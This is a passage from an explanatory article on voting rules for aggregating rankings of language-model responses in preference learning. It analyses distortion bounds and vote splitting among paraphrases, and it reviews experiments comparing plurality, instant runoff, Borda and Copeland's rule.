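These preferences also form a cycle, since romance beats art, art beats food and food beats romance. The three topics would have tied under Copeland's rule in the first dataset. Yet each description appeared in only one comparison, with one simulated annotator, much as Xiao and colleagues assume. Their theorem also requires a label for every pair and a score that can be set independently for each response. The networks here had to generalise across similar descriptions, which in effect averaged the single labels back into shares.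 It is therefore doubtful that one label per pair is enough to give a real reward model Copeland's ranking.

The study shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does. Procaccia and colleagues point out that an ordinary request to describe Paris might not produce such sharply separated topics. The cycle and the small gap between romance and art also made the result of the standard fit easy to change. The researchers also had to choose a space for the weights, and many points in the unit cube they used correspond to no sensible answer. When they repeated the test with a narrower space, romance again had the highest reward in both datasets.

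### Comparisons, cycles and sparse data

Each new response on a slate adds a comparison with every response already there, so 40 responses make 780 pairs. A jury of reward models can supply all of these comparisons from its rankings, but human annotators have to judge them.

It takes about 65 randomly chosen annotators to identify the winner of a 60 to 40 contest 95% of the time, and about 270 for a 55 to 45 contest. At 270 per pair, the 45 pairs among ten responses would need about 12,000 judgements. Paraphrases need the most judgements because annotators may divide almost evenly between them. Copeland's rule still gives a full point for winning such a contest, even if the result is mostly chance. Ranked pairs is less affected because it processes the smallest majorities last.

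In an ordinary training set, by contrast, a language model often writes two new responses for each comparison, so most pairs of responses have no judgements. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee, which assumes enough comparisons of every pair, doesn't strictly apply to this kind of data.

Cycles may be common on long slates. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, with only three annotators, the probability of a majority cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Many of these cycles wouldn't matter, because they would be among poor responses that some other response beats. None of these papers measures how often real annotators leave a slate without a Condorcet winner, which is when the pairwise rules can give different results.

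Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent AI systems train on majority labels. The developers used these labels to remove what they regarded as noise in the judgements, so they seem to have arrived at Copeland's rule without choosing it. The Habermas Machine, a 2024 system that drafts statements for a divided group to agree on, reportedly ranks its drafts by Schulze's method. A language model writes the drafts, and many of them probably resemble one another, which would be a good reason to prefer a rule that is independent of clones.

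## How much welfare the plurality winner can lose

On the original 100 ballots, plurality elects A (lending the money under a signed agreement), while the Borda count and Copeland's rule elect C (offering a smaller amount). Which choice is better depends on how strongly the annotators feel, and rankings don't record that. An annotator who ranks A above C might think C is much worse or only slightly worse.

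To study this loss of information, researchers assume that each voter has a utility for every response, a number measuring how much the voter values it, and ranks the responses in order of utility. A response's welfare is the sum of its utilities over all voters. In 2006, Procaccia and Rosenschein defined the distortion of a voting rule as the largest possible value of

welfare of the best response / welfare of the elected response,

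over all sets of ballots and all utilities that could have produced them. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always finds the best response. A distortion of 3 means that the winner can have as little as a third of the best response's welfare.

Suppose every annotator gives 0.5 to their first choice, 0.4 to their second and 0.1 to their third. Then C is the best response, and electing A loses about a fifth of the available welfare. But the same ballots fit very different utilities. The 45 supporters of A might value all three responses at 1/3 each, while everyone else gives 1 to their favourite and 0 to the rest.

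| Utilities | A | B | C | Best response's welfare divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for everyone | 32.5 | 26 | 41.5 | 1.28 |
| A's supporters indifferent, the others value only their favourite | 15 | 55 | 30 | 3.67 |

In the second row the best response is B (refusing), which loses both of its pairwise contests.

### When each voter's utilities add up to one

In both rows, each annotator's utilities add up to 1, which gives every annotator the same total influence. Under this unit-sum assumption, Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting*, give a formula for the worst ratio that a given set of ballots allows. If w is the winner among m candidates, the ratio is

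1 + m × S / plu(w).

Each voter who prefers a rival x to w adds 1/k to x's score, where k is x's place in that voter's ranking. S is the highest score of any rival. The fraction is 1/k because a voter who ranks x in kth place values k − 1 other responses at least as much, so x can have at most 1/k of that voter's total value.

For A, the largest total is 40, from the annotators who rank B first, so the ratio is 1 + 3 × 40/45, or 3.67. This makes the second row of the table the worst case for A. The worst ratio is 4.94 for B and 10 for C, which only 15 annotators rank first and the other 85 might not value at all. By this measure, plurality picks the safest of the three responses, even though C is the Condorcet winner.

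The same reasoning limits plurality's distortion in every election. With n voters and m candidates, the plurality winner has at least n/m first choices, and each of those voters gives it a utility of at least 1/m. Its welfare is therefore at least n/m². No candidate's welfare can exceed n, so the distortion is at most m². Caragiannis and colleagues lower this bound slightly to 1 + m(m − 1), which is 91 for ten responses.

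A limit of 91 is high, but no other deterministic rule (one that doesn't use chance) can avoid growth of this order. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) sketch the proof in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*. Suppose eight of ten responses get equal numbers of first choices. The other two, Y and Z, are never ranked first, but each is ranked second on half of the ballots.

If the rule elects Y or Z, the winner might have no welfare, because every voter might value only their favourite. If the rule elects one of the eight, suppose its supporters rank Y second and value all ten responses equally. The winner then gets n/8 × 1/10 = n/80. The half of the voters who rank Z second might value it as much as their favourite, at 1/2 each, which gives Z at least n/4. The ratio is then at least 20, and with m responses it is at least m(m − 2)/4.

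A small electorate also limits plurality's loss. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) gives the growth rate as m times the smaller of m and n. At least one voter ranks the winner first, and that first choice is worth at least 1/m, so the ratio cannot exceed nm. For five jurors choosing among 40 responses, the limit is therefore 200 rather than about 1,600.

Under the unit-sum assumption, Copeland's rule and the Borda count can lose all the available welfare, because they can elect a response that nobody ranks first. Suppose 99 annotators split equally among three favourites and all rank a fourth response second. The fourth response beats each of the others by 66 to 33, and both rules elect it. If each annotator values only their favourite, the winner's welfare is zero.

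### When costs are distances

Under the other common assumption, voters and candidates are points in a space, and distance measures disagreement. Each voter ranks nearer candidates higher. A candidate's social cost is its total distance to the voters, and the best candidate has the lowest. Distances must obey the triangle inequality, which means that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Distortion now compares the winner's social cost with the lowest social cost among the candidates.

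Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl (2015) introduced this version in *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences* and showed that Copeland's rule has a distortion of 5 regardless of the number of candidates. For plurality with m candidates, they proved a distortion of exactly 2m − 1, which is 19 for ten candidate responses.

To derive the limit on how much welfare plurality can lose, let W be the winner, X the best candidate and D the distance between them. Suppose k of the n voters prefer W to X.

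- Each of these k voters is at least D/2 from X, because they are at least as close to W and the two distances must add up to D or more. The social cost of X is therefore at least kD/2.
- For these k voters, W costs no more than X. For the other n − k, W costs at most D more than X, by the triangle inequality. The social cost of W therefore exceeds that of X by at most (n − k)D.

Dividing the second result by the first gives

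cost of W / cost of X ≤ 1 + 2(n − k)/k.

Everyone who ranks W first prefers it to X, so k is at least n/m under plurality. Substituting n/m for k gives 1 + 2(m − 1), or 2m − 1.

In the running election, the same inequality limits the ratio to 3.44 for A, 4 for B and 2.64 for C. C now has the best guarantee, whereas A had it when utilities added up to 1. The true worst cases may be lower, because the inequality ignores the rest of each ranking.

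No deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. Suppose 50 annotators prefer X, 50 prefer W and the rule elects W. The supporters of X might be exactly at X, and the supporters of W halfway between the two. If the halfway point is one unit from each response, the annotators' total distance is 50 to X and 150 to W. *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020) presents plurality matching, a rule that guarantees a ratio of at most 3 for any number of candidates.

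Instant runoff does much better than plurality. Skowron and Elkind (2017) prove in *Social Choice Under Metric Preferences* that its distortion keeps growing with m, but no faster than the logarithm of m. The Borda count has the same limit as plurality, 2m − 1.

### Paraphrases count towards m

In the bound 2m − 1, m is the number of responses on the slate, including those that give the same advice. Paraphrases alone can produce a loss close to this bound.

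Suppose the slate contains nine wordings of A and one of B, with A and B two units apart. Of 100 annotators, 89 are at A and split their votes as evenly as possible among its wordings, so no wording gets more than 10. The other 11 are halfway between A and B and vote for B, which wins. The annotators' total distance from B is 11 + 89 × 2 = 189, about 17 times their total distance from A, which is 11. With a single wording of A, A would win by 89 to 11 and no welfare would be lost.

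The slate offers two kinds of advice in both cases. Plurality's limit is 3 with one response for each kind, but the extra wordings raise it to 19. Copeland's limit stays at 5.

Paraphrases cause a different problem when utilities must add up to 1, because they change how we measure welfare. Suppose each annotator scores their favourite of three kinds of advice 5, their second 4 and their last 1, and we divide each score by the annotator's total over the slate. Adding more wordings of A raises that total and so lowers the utility of each response, even though no one's scores for the three kinds of advice have changed.

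| Wordings of A | Welfare of each wording of A | Welfare of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5 | 26.0 |
| 2 | 22.9 | 22.3 |
| 3 | 17.9 | 19.8 |

With three wordings, refusing has higher measured welfare than lending because A's supporters must divide their influence among three responses they like, while B's supporters still have only one favourite. Distances avoid this problem, since adding a paraphrase doesn't change any annotator's position, and two wordings that are close together must be nearly the same distance from each annotator. This is a good reason to trust the metric results more for slates with many near-duplicates.

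### Noisy voters

Distortion describes the worst possible election, and ordinary elections can be much milder, as the ratio of 1.28 in the first example shows. A rule designed for the worst case may do badly on average. In tests by Caragiannis and colleagues on synthetic and real data, a rule that minimises regret, the largest possible difference in welfare between the best choice and the winner, had lower average distortion than the rule that minimises worst-case distortion. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues, 2023) replaces the worst case with an expected value over a distribution of utilities.

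The classical results also assume that voters rank responses exactly in order of utility. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, drop this assumption. Each voter has their own utility u, between 0 and 1, for each response and ranks the responses from the top by the Luce model, choosing each next response with probability proportional to exp(βu). A larger β means less noise. Their results are for very large electorates.

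Noise can help a voting rule because it makes the votes depend on how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 annotators value W at 0.1 more than X, while 40 value X at 1 and W at 0. With exact rankings, W wins by 60 to 40. With noisy rankings at β = 5, each of the 60 has only a 62% chance of ranking W above X, while the 40 almost always rank X higher. W can expect about 38 votes, so X wins, and X has the higher total value.

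For both the Borda count and Copeland's rule, Alipour and Goyal prove that the distortion is at most

β(1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

which is about 5.07 when β = 5. The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula. As β increases, weak preferences look more like strong ones and the limit rises. For large β, both rules have elections that come close to it.

Plurality's distortion can still be high when votes are noisy. Alipour and Goyal show that it is at least about half the smaller of m and exp(β), minus 1. Their example is another split vote, in which one small group values only W, while everyone else values all the other candidates equally and W not at all.

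With ten responses and β = 5, W can win even if only 10.6% of voters value it. It gets just over a tenth of the first choices, and the other nine responses get slightly less than a tenth each. Any of those nine would provide more than eight times as much welfare. In elections of this kind, plurality's loss can exceed the limit for Borda and Copeland when there are seven or more responses. Plurality's worst case may be far higher, since the upper limit Alipour and Goyal prove for ten responses is about 355.

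They also study random dictator, which picks one voter at random and elects that voter's favourite. Its distortion is at most m × exp(β), and is close to m when there is very little noise. In the bad case, every voter rates the same compromise candidate almost as high as possible but slightly prefers a favourite that few others value. Random dictator then almost always elects one of these favourites.

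The ratio can exaggerate small losses, as Alipour and Goyal acknowledge, because voters in this model respond to differences in utility. If everyone values one response at 0.01 and another at 0.001, the vote is close to a coin toss. Electing the worse response counts as a tenfold loss, although neither is worth much to anyone.

### Which results depend on the utility assumption

| Rule | Utilities add up to 1, exact rankings | Distances, exact rankings | Utilities from 0 to 1, noisy rankings |
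|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Grows as m² | 2m − 1 | At least about half the smaller of m and exp(β) |
| Copeland | No limit | 5 | At most about β |
| Borda | No limit | 2m − 1 | At most about β |
| Random dictator | Grows as m^1.5 | Just under 3 | Grows with m |

Plurality's worst case gets worse with more candidates under all three sets of assumptions, although it eventually levels off when voters are noisy. Its advantage over Copeland and Borda under the unit-sum assumption is much less robust, because it holds only when rankings are exact. Utilities that add up to 1 also lie between 0 and 1, so the limits for noisy voters apply to them, and a small amount of noise is enough to give Copeland and Borda a finite limit.

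We can't tell from the ballots which assumption is right. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl prove that every set of rankings fits some arrangement of points, and it is just as easy to find utilities that fit the rankings and add up to 1. A developer has to justify the assumption in some other way, for example by asking annotators how much they care about the difference between two responses.

A developer who can't decide between the two classical assumptions could use a rule that works under both. The rule in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah, 2023) first removes every candidate whose number of first choices falls below a threshold, which limits the loss when utilities add up to 1. It then runs plurality veto on the rest. Each candidate starts with one token per first choice, and voters take turns removing a token from the remaining candidate they like least, until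 one token is left. The rule has a metric distortion of just over 9 and a unit-sum distortion that grows as m², the best possible order. But Alipour and Goyal show that its distortion can grow with the logarithm of m when voters are noisy.

### How often plurality elects the Condorcet winner

None of these limits measures how often plurality fails to select a Condorcet winner. That frequency depends on both the number of candidates and how we model the voters.

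Suppose a large number of annotators are spread evenly along a line, from those most willing to lend to those least willing. We place the responses on the line at random, and each annotator prefers the nearest one. The Condorcet winner is the response nearest to the annotator in the middle. When there are only a few responses, we can calculate the exact probability that plurality elects the Condorcet winner.

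| Responses | Probability that plurality elects the Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 4 | 44% |
| 5 | 34% |

With three responses, one of the two outer ones is the Condorcet winner half of the time. It then has more than half of the first choices, so plurality elects it. The middle response is the Condorcet winner the other half of the time, but it loses votes to neighbours on both sides, and plurality elects it in only two out of nine such cases. Overall, plurality elects the Condorcet winner 61% of the time. Instant runoff does so 81% of the time, because when the middle response is the Condorcet winner, it only has to avoid coming last in the first round.

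The probability keeps falling as the number of responses grows, to about 3% with 100. With that many, the response with the most first choices could be almost anywhere on the line, and it is the Condorcet winner only if the middle annotator is one of its few supporters.

Other voter models give very different results. If all voters follow a Luce model with the same values, the most valued response is both the most likely first choice and the favourite in every pair. With enough voters, plurality then almost always elects the Condorcet winner, even with 100 candidates. However, this model leaves out the vote splitting that paraphrases can cause when annotators disagree.

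## Experiments that ran plurality beside other rules

In theory, plurality does worse with near-duplicate responses when supporters of a position disagree about its best wording. Testing this requires a set of free-text responses that includes near-duplicates, voters who rank every response, and the same rankings counted under several rules. Freedman's experiment has all three. Most other comparisons of plurality with ranked rules use exam questions, whose answer options are fixed and rarely alike.

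### Freedman's slates and jurors

Freedman chose three questions on which views have changed greatly since the sixteenth century: whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men, whether marriage should be a lifelong union between a man and a woman with the husband as head of the household, and whether the state should prosecute and punish people accused of witchcraft. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote ten answers to each question, each 50 to 60 words long.

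Each answer had a target profile of six numbers between −2 and 2, which set how strongly it should uphold or reject the six foundations of a moral psychology questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. To create near-duplicates, Freedman gave several answers the same target and asked for "genuinely different wordings of essentially the same position". On women's rights, two answers defend equal rights and three argue that God gave the sexes different roles. The marriage slate has two pairs of near-duplicates. On witchcraft, three answers demand punishment and two call the accusations superstition.

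Two fresh copies of Claude Opus 5 then rated every answer on the six foundations without seeing the targets, and their average ratings became the answer's features. They gave the same number 93.4% of the time and never differed by more than one point. The ratings are repeatable, but they could still be wrong, since the raters were copies of the model that wrote the answers.

The jurors were simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Each century had two groups, and members' weights on the six foundations varied around their group's average. Freedman set the averages by hand, giving earlier centuries more weight on loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality and less on equality. As she points out, the choices of a jury from one century therefore follow largely from the design.

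Each simulated person made 20 comparisons between answers to other questions, such as whether blasphemy should be a crime. Freedman fitted a reward model to each person's choices, with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, the weights would grow without limit whenever some set of weights fit all 20 of a person's choices. The fitted models then ranked the ten answers, so the ballots include estimation errors.

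Each jury had 30 members, either all from one century or ten from each of three centuries. Three questions and four kinds of jury made 12 cases. For each case, Freedman drew 200 juries, with new members every time, and counted their ballots by plurality, instant runoff, Borda and Copeland's rule.

### How often the rules agreed

For each rule and each case, we can take the response that won most often over the 200 draws.

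| Jury | Cases | All four rules share the most frequent winner | Plurality and instant runoff share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One century | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Mixed | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Plurality and instant runoff agree in all 12 cases, unlike in the election with two wordings of A, where plurality elected B and instant runoff elected A1. In the four cases without full agreement, Borda or Copeland's rule differs. Both of these rules can elect a compromise like C in the original election, and a mixed jury is more likely to need one.

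However, two rules can share a most frequent winner and still disagree in many individual elections. On the marriage question with a twenty-first-century jury, the shared winner won 89% of draws under plurality and 64% under instant runoff, so the two rules elected different responses in at least a quarter of those draws. Vote splitting among near-duplicates may explain some of these disagreements, but instant runoff could also have transferred votes between answers that take different positions, and the frequencies don't distinguish the two explanations.

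Picking the candidate that wins the most draws is also a plurality count, with draws in place of voters, so near-duplicates can split the wins here too. If two wordings of one position each won 30% of draws and a different position won 40%, the different position would win. Adding up the wins for all versions of a position before picking a winner would be safer.

### Why the near-duplicates may not have split the vote

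The published ratings suggest that supporters of a position seldom divided between its near-duplicates in Freedman's experiment.

| Near-duplicates | How their ratings differ | Which one a juror prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Women's rights 1 and 2 (equal rights) | Not at all | Tied for every juror |
| Women's rights 4, 5 and 6 (God-given roles) | 6 is one point higher on loyalty than 4 and 5, which are identical | 6, if the juror values loyalty |
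| Marriage 1 and 2 (partnership of equals) | Not at all | Tied for every juror |
| Marriage 3 and 4 (husband as head) | 4 is half a point higher on purity and half a point lower on equality | 4, if the juror gives purity more weight than equality |
| Witchcraft 1, 2 and 3 (punish) | 3 is half a point higher than 1 on authority, and half a point higher than 2 on care | 3, if the juror values both |
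| Witchcraft 4 and 5 (superstition) | Not at all | Tied for every juror |

In three of the six sets, one version suits the position's likely supporters better than the others. People who want to punish witches on religious grounds usually value authority, and if they also value care, they rank response 3 above 1 and 2. With the average weights Freedman gave her traditionalists, this holds for about 95% of the sixteenth-century group and 99% of the twentieth-century group. Nearly all the votes for these three responses would then go to response 3.

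The fitted models will concentrate the votes less than this. With only 20 comparisons per person, some jurors who value care slightly will get a negative fitted weight for it, and they will rank response 2 first among the three. These few votes could change the result only if the election is close.

Without response 3, the result might have been different. Response 1 scores half a point higher than response 2 on care and half a point lower on authority, a trade-off that divides the twentieth-century traditionalists about evenly. Suppose 18 jurors want punishment and 10 prefer response 4, which calls the accusations superstition. If response 3 is a candidate, it wins with about 18 votes. If it isn't, responses 1 and 2 split those votes about evenly, and response 4 wins with 10.

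The other three sets are pairs with identical ratings, so their votes depend, as with exact copies, on how the software orders equal scores. Freedman says she took the lowest-numbered winner when a rule returned several, but she does not say how a juror's ballot orders two tied responses. A fixed order is more likely, since ordinary sorting routines use one. With 14 jurors for equal rights and 10 for response 6, a fixed order would make response 1 win by 14 to 10. If ties were ordered at random, responses 1 and 2 would get about 7 votes each and response 6 would win.

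The ratings also leave out most of the differences between two paraphrases. On witchcraft, response 4 argues in general terms that the accused are nearly always poor, lonely old women. Response 5 describes a widow whose accusers kept her awake for days until she named her neighbours. Human readers who agree with both could easily disagree about which is better, but the simulation represents each response to its jurors only by six ratings, which are the same for both. A one-point difference on a single foundation can also move nearly all of a position's votes. On women's rights, both raters gave response 6 one point for loyalty and response 5 none, although response 5 also appeals to the nation and "our people's order".

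Some of the similarities were not planned. Response 7 on witchcraft was meant to leave the matter to the church, but the generating model was given only the six target numbers and wrote that the magistrate rightly acts to root witchcraft out. Response 10 also demands punishment, so half of the responses in the slate answer yes. Response 7 has ratings close to those of response 3 but is lower on care, proportionality and authority, so jurors who value all three again prefer response 3.

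Identical targets also don't always produce strict clones. A juror with weights of 0.6 on care, 0.9 on loyalty, 0.8 on authority and 0.6 on purity would score witchcraft response 3 at 3.9, response 10 at 3.7 and response 1 at 3.5. These scores leave out proportionality, on which all three responses have the same rating. Freedman designed responses 1 and 3 as near-duplicates, but this juror ranks response 10, about treason against the king, between them, so they are only approximate clones.

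This explanation is inferred from the ratings, and the experiment did not test it. The juries from a single century also have a simpler explanation. Their members have similar weights, so one position may often have more than twice the support of its strongest rival, which is enough to win even when two versions of it split its votes. Counts of first choices for each position would show which explanation is right.

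### An earlier jury of real annotators

An earlier version of Freedman's paper drew its twenty-first-century jurors from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 real people from many countries judged chatbot responses in 2023. These jurors' reward models used eight features learned from the data instead of six moral foundations. To simulate jurors from earlier centuries, it used language models that other researchers had trained on historical texts, with each juror given the role of a person such as a Russian Orthodox monk.

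The juries voted on a different set of ten responses to the question about women's rights. Freedman deliberately kept near-duplicates out of this set by asking a language model for varied responses and filtering them by hand.

| Jury | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from the sixteenth century | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 from the twentieth century | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
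| 10 PRISM annotators | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| All 30 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Plurality and instant runoff disagree here for the PRISM annotators. The ten annotators' rankings had little in common, with an average correlation of −0.091, close to the minimum possible for ten rankings (−1/9, or about −0.111). With ten voters this divided over ten responses, a response could win the plurality count with only two or three votes, and one changed vote could change the winner. Each row describes a single jury, so the table doesn't show how often another ten annotators would have produced the same disagreement.

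Another reason for doubt is that both juries seem to have changed sides when the same question came with different answers. When the only answers were "Yes" and "No", the twentieth-century jury chose "No" and the PRISM jury chose "Yes". With ten responses, the twentieth-century jury elected response 4, which begins with "Yes" and argues for rethinking institutions such as marriage. Under instant runoff and Borda, the PRISM jury elected response 2, which holds that God and nature assign men and women distinct roles. The style of the longer responses may have influenced the fitted models as much as the positions those responses took.

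Freedman describes the demonstration as too limited to support general conclusions about when, and how much, the choice of voting rule matters. It does show that the rules can give different results on the same ballots. The two versions together suggest that this is more likely when the jury is divided, but neither varies how divided the jury is while keeping everything else the same.

### Exam questions with fixed options

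Zhao and colleagues provide much more data, though their candidates were of a different kind, the answer options of three multiple-choice tests. The tests were MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which have four options per question, and MMLU-Pro, which has ten. Ten copies of one language model ranked the options independently, and the researchers counted the same rankings under several rules. They did this with eight models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and averaged accuracy over five runs.

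The table gives each rule's accuracy minus plurality's, in percentage points, averaged over the eight models. The last column gives the largest loss and gain for any one model on any one test.

| Rule | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro | Largest loss and gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 | −0.6 and +0.4 |
| Borda | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.4 | −1.6 and +2.3 |
| Ranked pairs | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.6 and +1.2 |

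On average, every ranked rule came within less than half a point of plurality on every test. Voting at all made more difference, as plurality was about 1.6 points more accurate than a single copy chosen at random. For GPT-4 on MMLU, plurality raised accuracy from 75.6% to 82.5%, while the other rules all reached 81.9%.

The rules had few chances to produce different winners. When six of the ten copies rank the same option first, only Borda can elect a different one, which may be why its results vary the most. Copies of one model will often share a first choice, particularly when there are only four options. The ranked rules did relatively better on MMLU-Pro, where having ten options makes a majority less likely.

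Zhao and colleagues also replaced some of the ten voters with ones that ranked the options at random. Most rules kept their accuracy until there were four random voters. Plurality held up well against the more sophisticated rules, which surprised the researchers. It did worse when they checked whether the correct answer was among the top two or three, probably because options with no first choices all tie at zero. This weakness matters to a developer who wants to rule out bad responses rather than pick a single one.

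The main limitation here is that the options were fixed. Test writers try to make the wrong options differ from the right one, and two options with the same meaning would usually be a mistake, so these results don't show how plurality handles paraphrases. They do suggest that plurality is a strong baseline when voters mostly agree, the options are distinct and one of them is correct.

### When the ballots change as well

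A comparison can also mislead if the rules are applied to different ballots. In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) asked a model to answer each question eight times. For the majority vote, which is plurality, each response gave one answer. For the ranked rules, they used a different prompt, which asked for several answers in order of likelihood. They counted these rankings by instant runoff, Borda, and a rule that gives an answer 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

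The ranked rules were usually more accurate. These are the averages over six tasks for three of the models.

| Model | Majority vote | Instant runoff | Borda | Reciprocal ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 60.1% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 65.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.4% | 76.3% | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.9% | 87.4% | 87.1% | 87.3% |

For each model, the three ranked rules score within half a point of one another, and for the two weaker models all three beat the majority vote by more than four points. If the counting rule were responsible for this gain, we might expect instant runoff and Borda to differ more, because they use the lower ranks in very different ways. The gain may instead come from asking for several answers, which could make the model consider alternatives and choose a better first answer.

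When Wang and colleagues took the top answer from a single ranked response, without any voting, accuracy didn't consistently improve, and it fell on WikiData, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions. But the ranked methods still beat the majority vote on WikiData when ballots were limited to one answer each. With one answer per ballot, all of the rules are the same as plurality, so the counting rule can't explain that gain. Accuracy rose further as the ballots grew longer. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the ranked methods moved ahead only when ballots had at least two answers. Lower ranks therefore probably helped, but the averages in the table overstate their contribution. A plurality count of the first places on the ranked ballots would separate the effect of the lower ranks from the gain that occurs without them.

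Three of the six tasks used fixed options. In the other three, the model wrote a short free-text answer, such as a date or an unscrambled word. Answers this short leave little room for paraphrase. The ballots for a question could also contain different candidates, because the model wrote a new list in each response.

In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) repeated a human voting experiment with two language models, GPT-4 and Llama 2, as the voters. The voting method and the order of the options both influenced the outcome. Giving the models varied personas reduced some of these biases. The models voted on a fixed set of options from the human experiment, not on responses that a model had just written.

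Order still matters for near-duplicates. If a model tends to favour whichever of two similar responses it reads first, showing every voter the same order will concentrate the votes on one paraphrase. Shuffling the order for each voter, a common precaution against this bias, would split those votes between the paraphrases. A developer who corrects for order bias could therefore make plurality more vulnerable to paraphrases.

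### Rankings of free-text responses

*LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an election among chatbot responses. Six models answered each question, then each ranked all six responses, including its own, without being told who had written them. The researchers combined the rankings by several rules and compared the results with the models' order on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between pairs of responses. They didn't use plurality, but their rules included Borda, Copeland's, instant runoff and Kemeny–Young, which finds the ranking that disagrees with the ballots on the fewest pairs.

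On one set of general questions, the average correlation with the human ranking was 0.37 for Kemeny–Young, 0.34 for Copeland's rule and 0.30 for Borda. Instant runoff averaged −0.15, whereas a random ordering would average about zero. Self-preference may explain the negative result. Gao and colleagues found that models tend to favour their own responses. If all six models rank themselves first, every response has one first choice and instant runoff starts with a six-way tie. The order of elimination then depends heavily on how the software breaks ties, and a fixed tie-breaking order could run against the human ranking.

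Plurality would have had the same difficulty, because six equal votes don't indicate which response is best. A jury that doesn't write the responses avoids this problem. The study also judges each rule by its whole ranking, but a chatbot needs only the winner, so instant runoff's ordering of the losers doesn't affect what the user reads.

The responses were free text, but Gao and colleagues didn't control how similar they were. Six correct solutions to a mathematics problem might be near-duplicates, while six short stories probably wouldn't be. Other large comparisons are less relevant to the question. For example, *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) applies 72 ranking methods to 20 models, but it ranks the models rather than their responses.

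### The missing control

None of these experiments counts the same ballots with and without the near-duplicates. When plurality and instant runoff agree on one of Freedman's slates, the near-duplicates may have had no effect or may have changed the winner under both rules. When the rules disagree, the cause might be the near-duplicates or instant runoff's usual vote transfers between different positions.

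The control would need no new scoring, because Freedman's jurors score each response separately. Deleting a response from a ballot doesn't change the other scores, so it leaves exactly the ranking that the juror would have submitted on the shorter slate. For every draw, a researcher could delete all but one version of each position, recount the ballots under the four rules, and record how often the winning position changes. A change from response 1 to response 2 wouldn't count if both defend equal rights.

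The result would depend on which version remains. In the witchcraft example, deleting response 1 or 2 would barely affect plurality, because response 3 already has nearly all of their supporters' votes. Deleting response 3 alone could split those votes between the other two. The test should therefore delete each version in turn and also reduce each position to one version. For the pairs with identical ratings, it should run once with ties broken in a fixed order and once in a random order.

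Instant runoff should pass when the deleted response is a strict clone, except perhaps when several responses tie for the win. For approximate clones, the recount would measure how often instant runoff, Borda and Copeland's rule fail on slates that a language model wrote.

The ratings would still limit what such a test could find, because they show no differences in three of the six sets. The reward models from the earlier version might do better, since they score text through learned features and would probably give two paraphrases slightly different scores. Using those models as jurors on the later slates would combine real annotators' preferences with deliberate near-duplicates.

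A researcher who deletes a response from human voters' ballots assumes that they would have ranked the others the same way without it. But reading a second version of an argument might make it more persuasive, or more tiresome. To check this, the researcher could show different slates to randomly chosen groups, but the groups would need to be large. If the population divides 45% for A, 40% for B and 15% for C, B will beat A in about 27% of random samples of 100 annotators, even without an added paraphrase.

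## Merging similar responses before the count

A developer can fix a split vote without asking annotators for more than one choice by grouping the responses that give the same answer, adding up each group's votes, and returning one response from the winning group. In the election with two wordings of A (lending the money under a signed agreement), A1's 23 votes and A2's 22 make 45. B (refusing) has 40 and C (offering a smaller amount) has 15, so A wins, as it did without the paraphrase.

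C beats every other response head to head but still comes last, because merging only restores the original plurality count, which ignores second choices. Merging also leaves the vote split between different kinds of advice. If six of A's supporters came to prefer C, B would win with 40 votes to A's 39, even though 60 annotators rank refusing last.

The developer then has to choose between A1 and A2. A1 leads by 23 votes to 22, but those votes come only from people who want to lend. Nearly all of B's supporters might prefer A2 to A1, and a one-choice ballot doesn't record that preference. A second vote between the two wordings, open to all 100 annotators, would settle the choice.

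### Why a discount for crowded responses would backfire

Procaccia and colleagues propose a weighted reward-model fit that handles near-duplicates by giving each less weight. Using the same weights in a plurality count would make the problem worse.

In a Borda-like fit, the discount offsets the extra wins a response gets by beating several copies of the same answer. Under plurality, a copy only takes votes from the other versions of its answer. Suppose lending, refusing and offering less each get a third of the weight, A1 and A2 split lending's third equally, and we multiply each response's votes by its weight.

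| Response | Votes | Weight | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 23 | 1/6 | 3.8 |
| A2 | 22 | 1/6 | 3.7 |
| B | 40 | 1/3 | 13.3 |
| C | 15 | 1/3 | 5.0 |

A1 now trails C as well as B. It had already lost half of its votes to the paraphrase, and the discount halves what remains.

Adding the votes for the two versions gives lending 45 votes however its supporters divide between them. Multiplying each response's votes by the number of versions works only when the supporters divide almost evenly. They did here, so A1 would get 46 votes and beat B. But if 40 of them had chosen A1, doubling would give it 80 votes from a group of 45 people.

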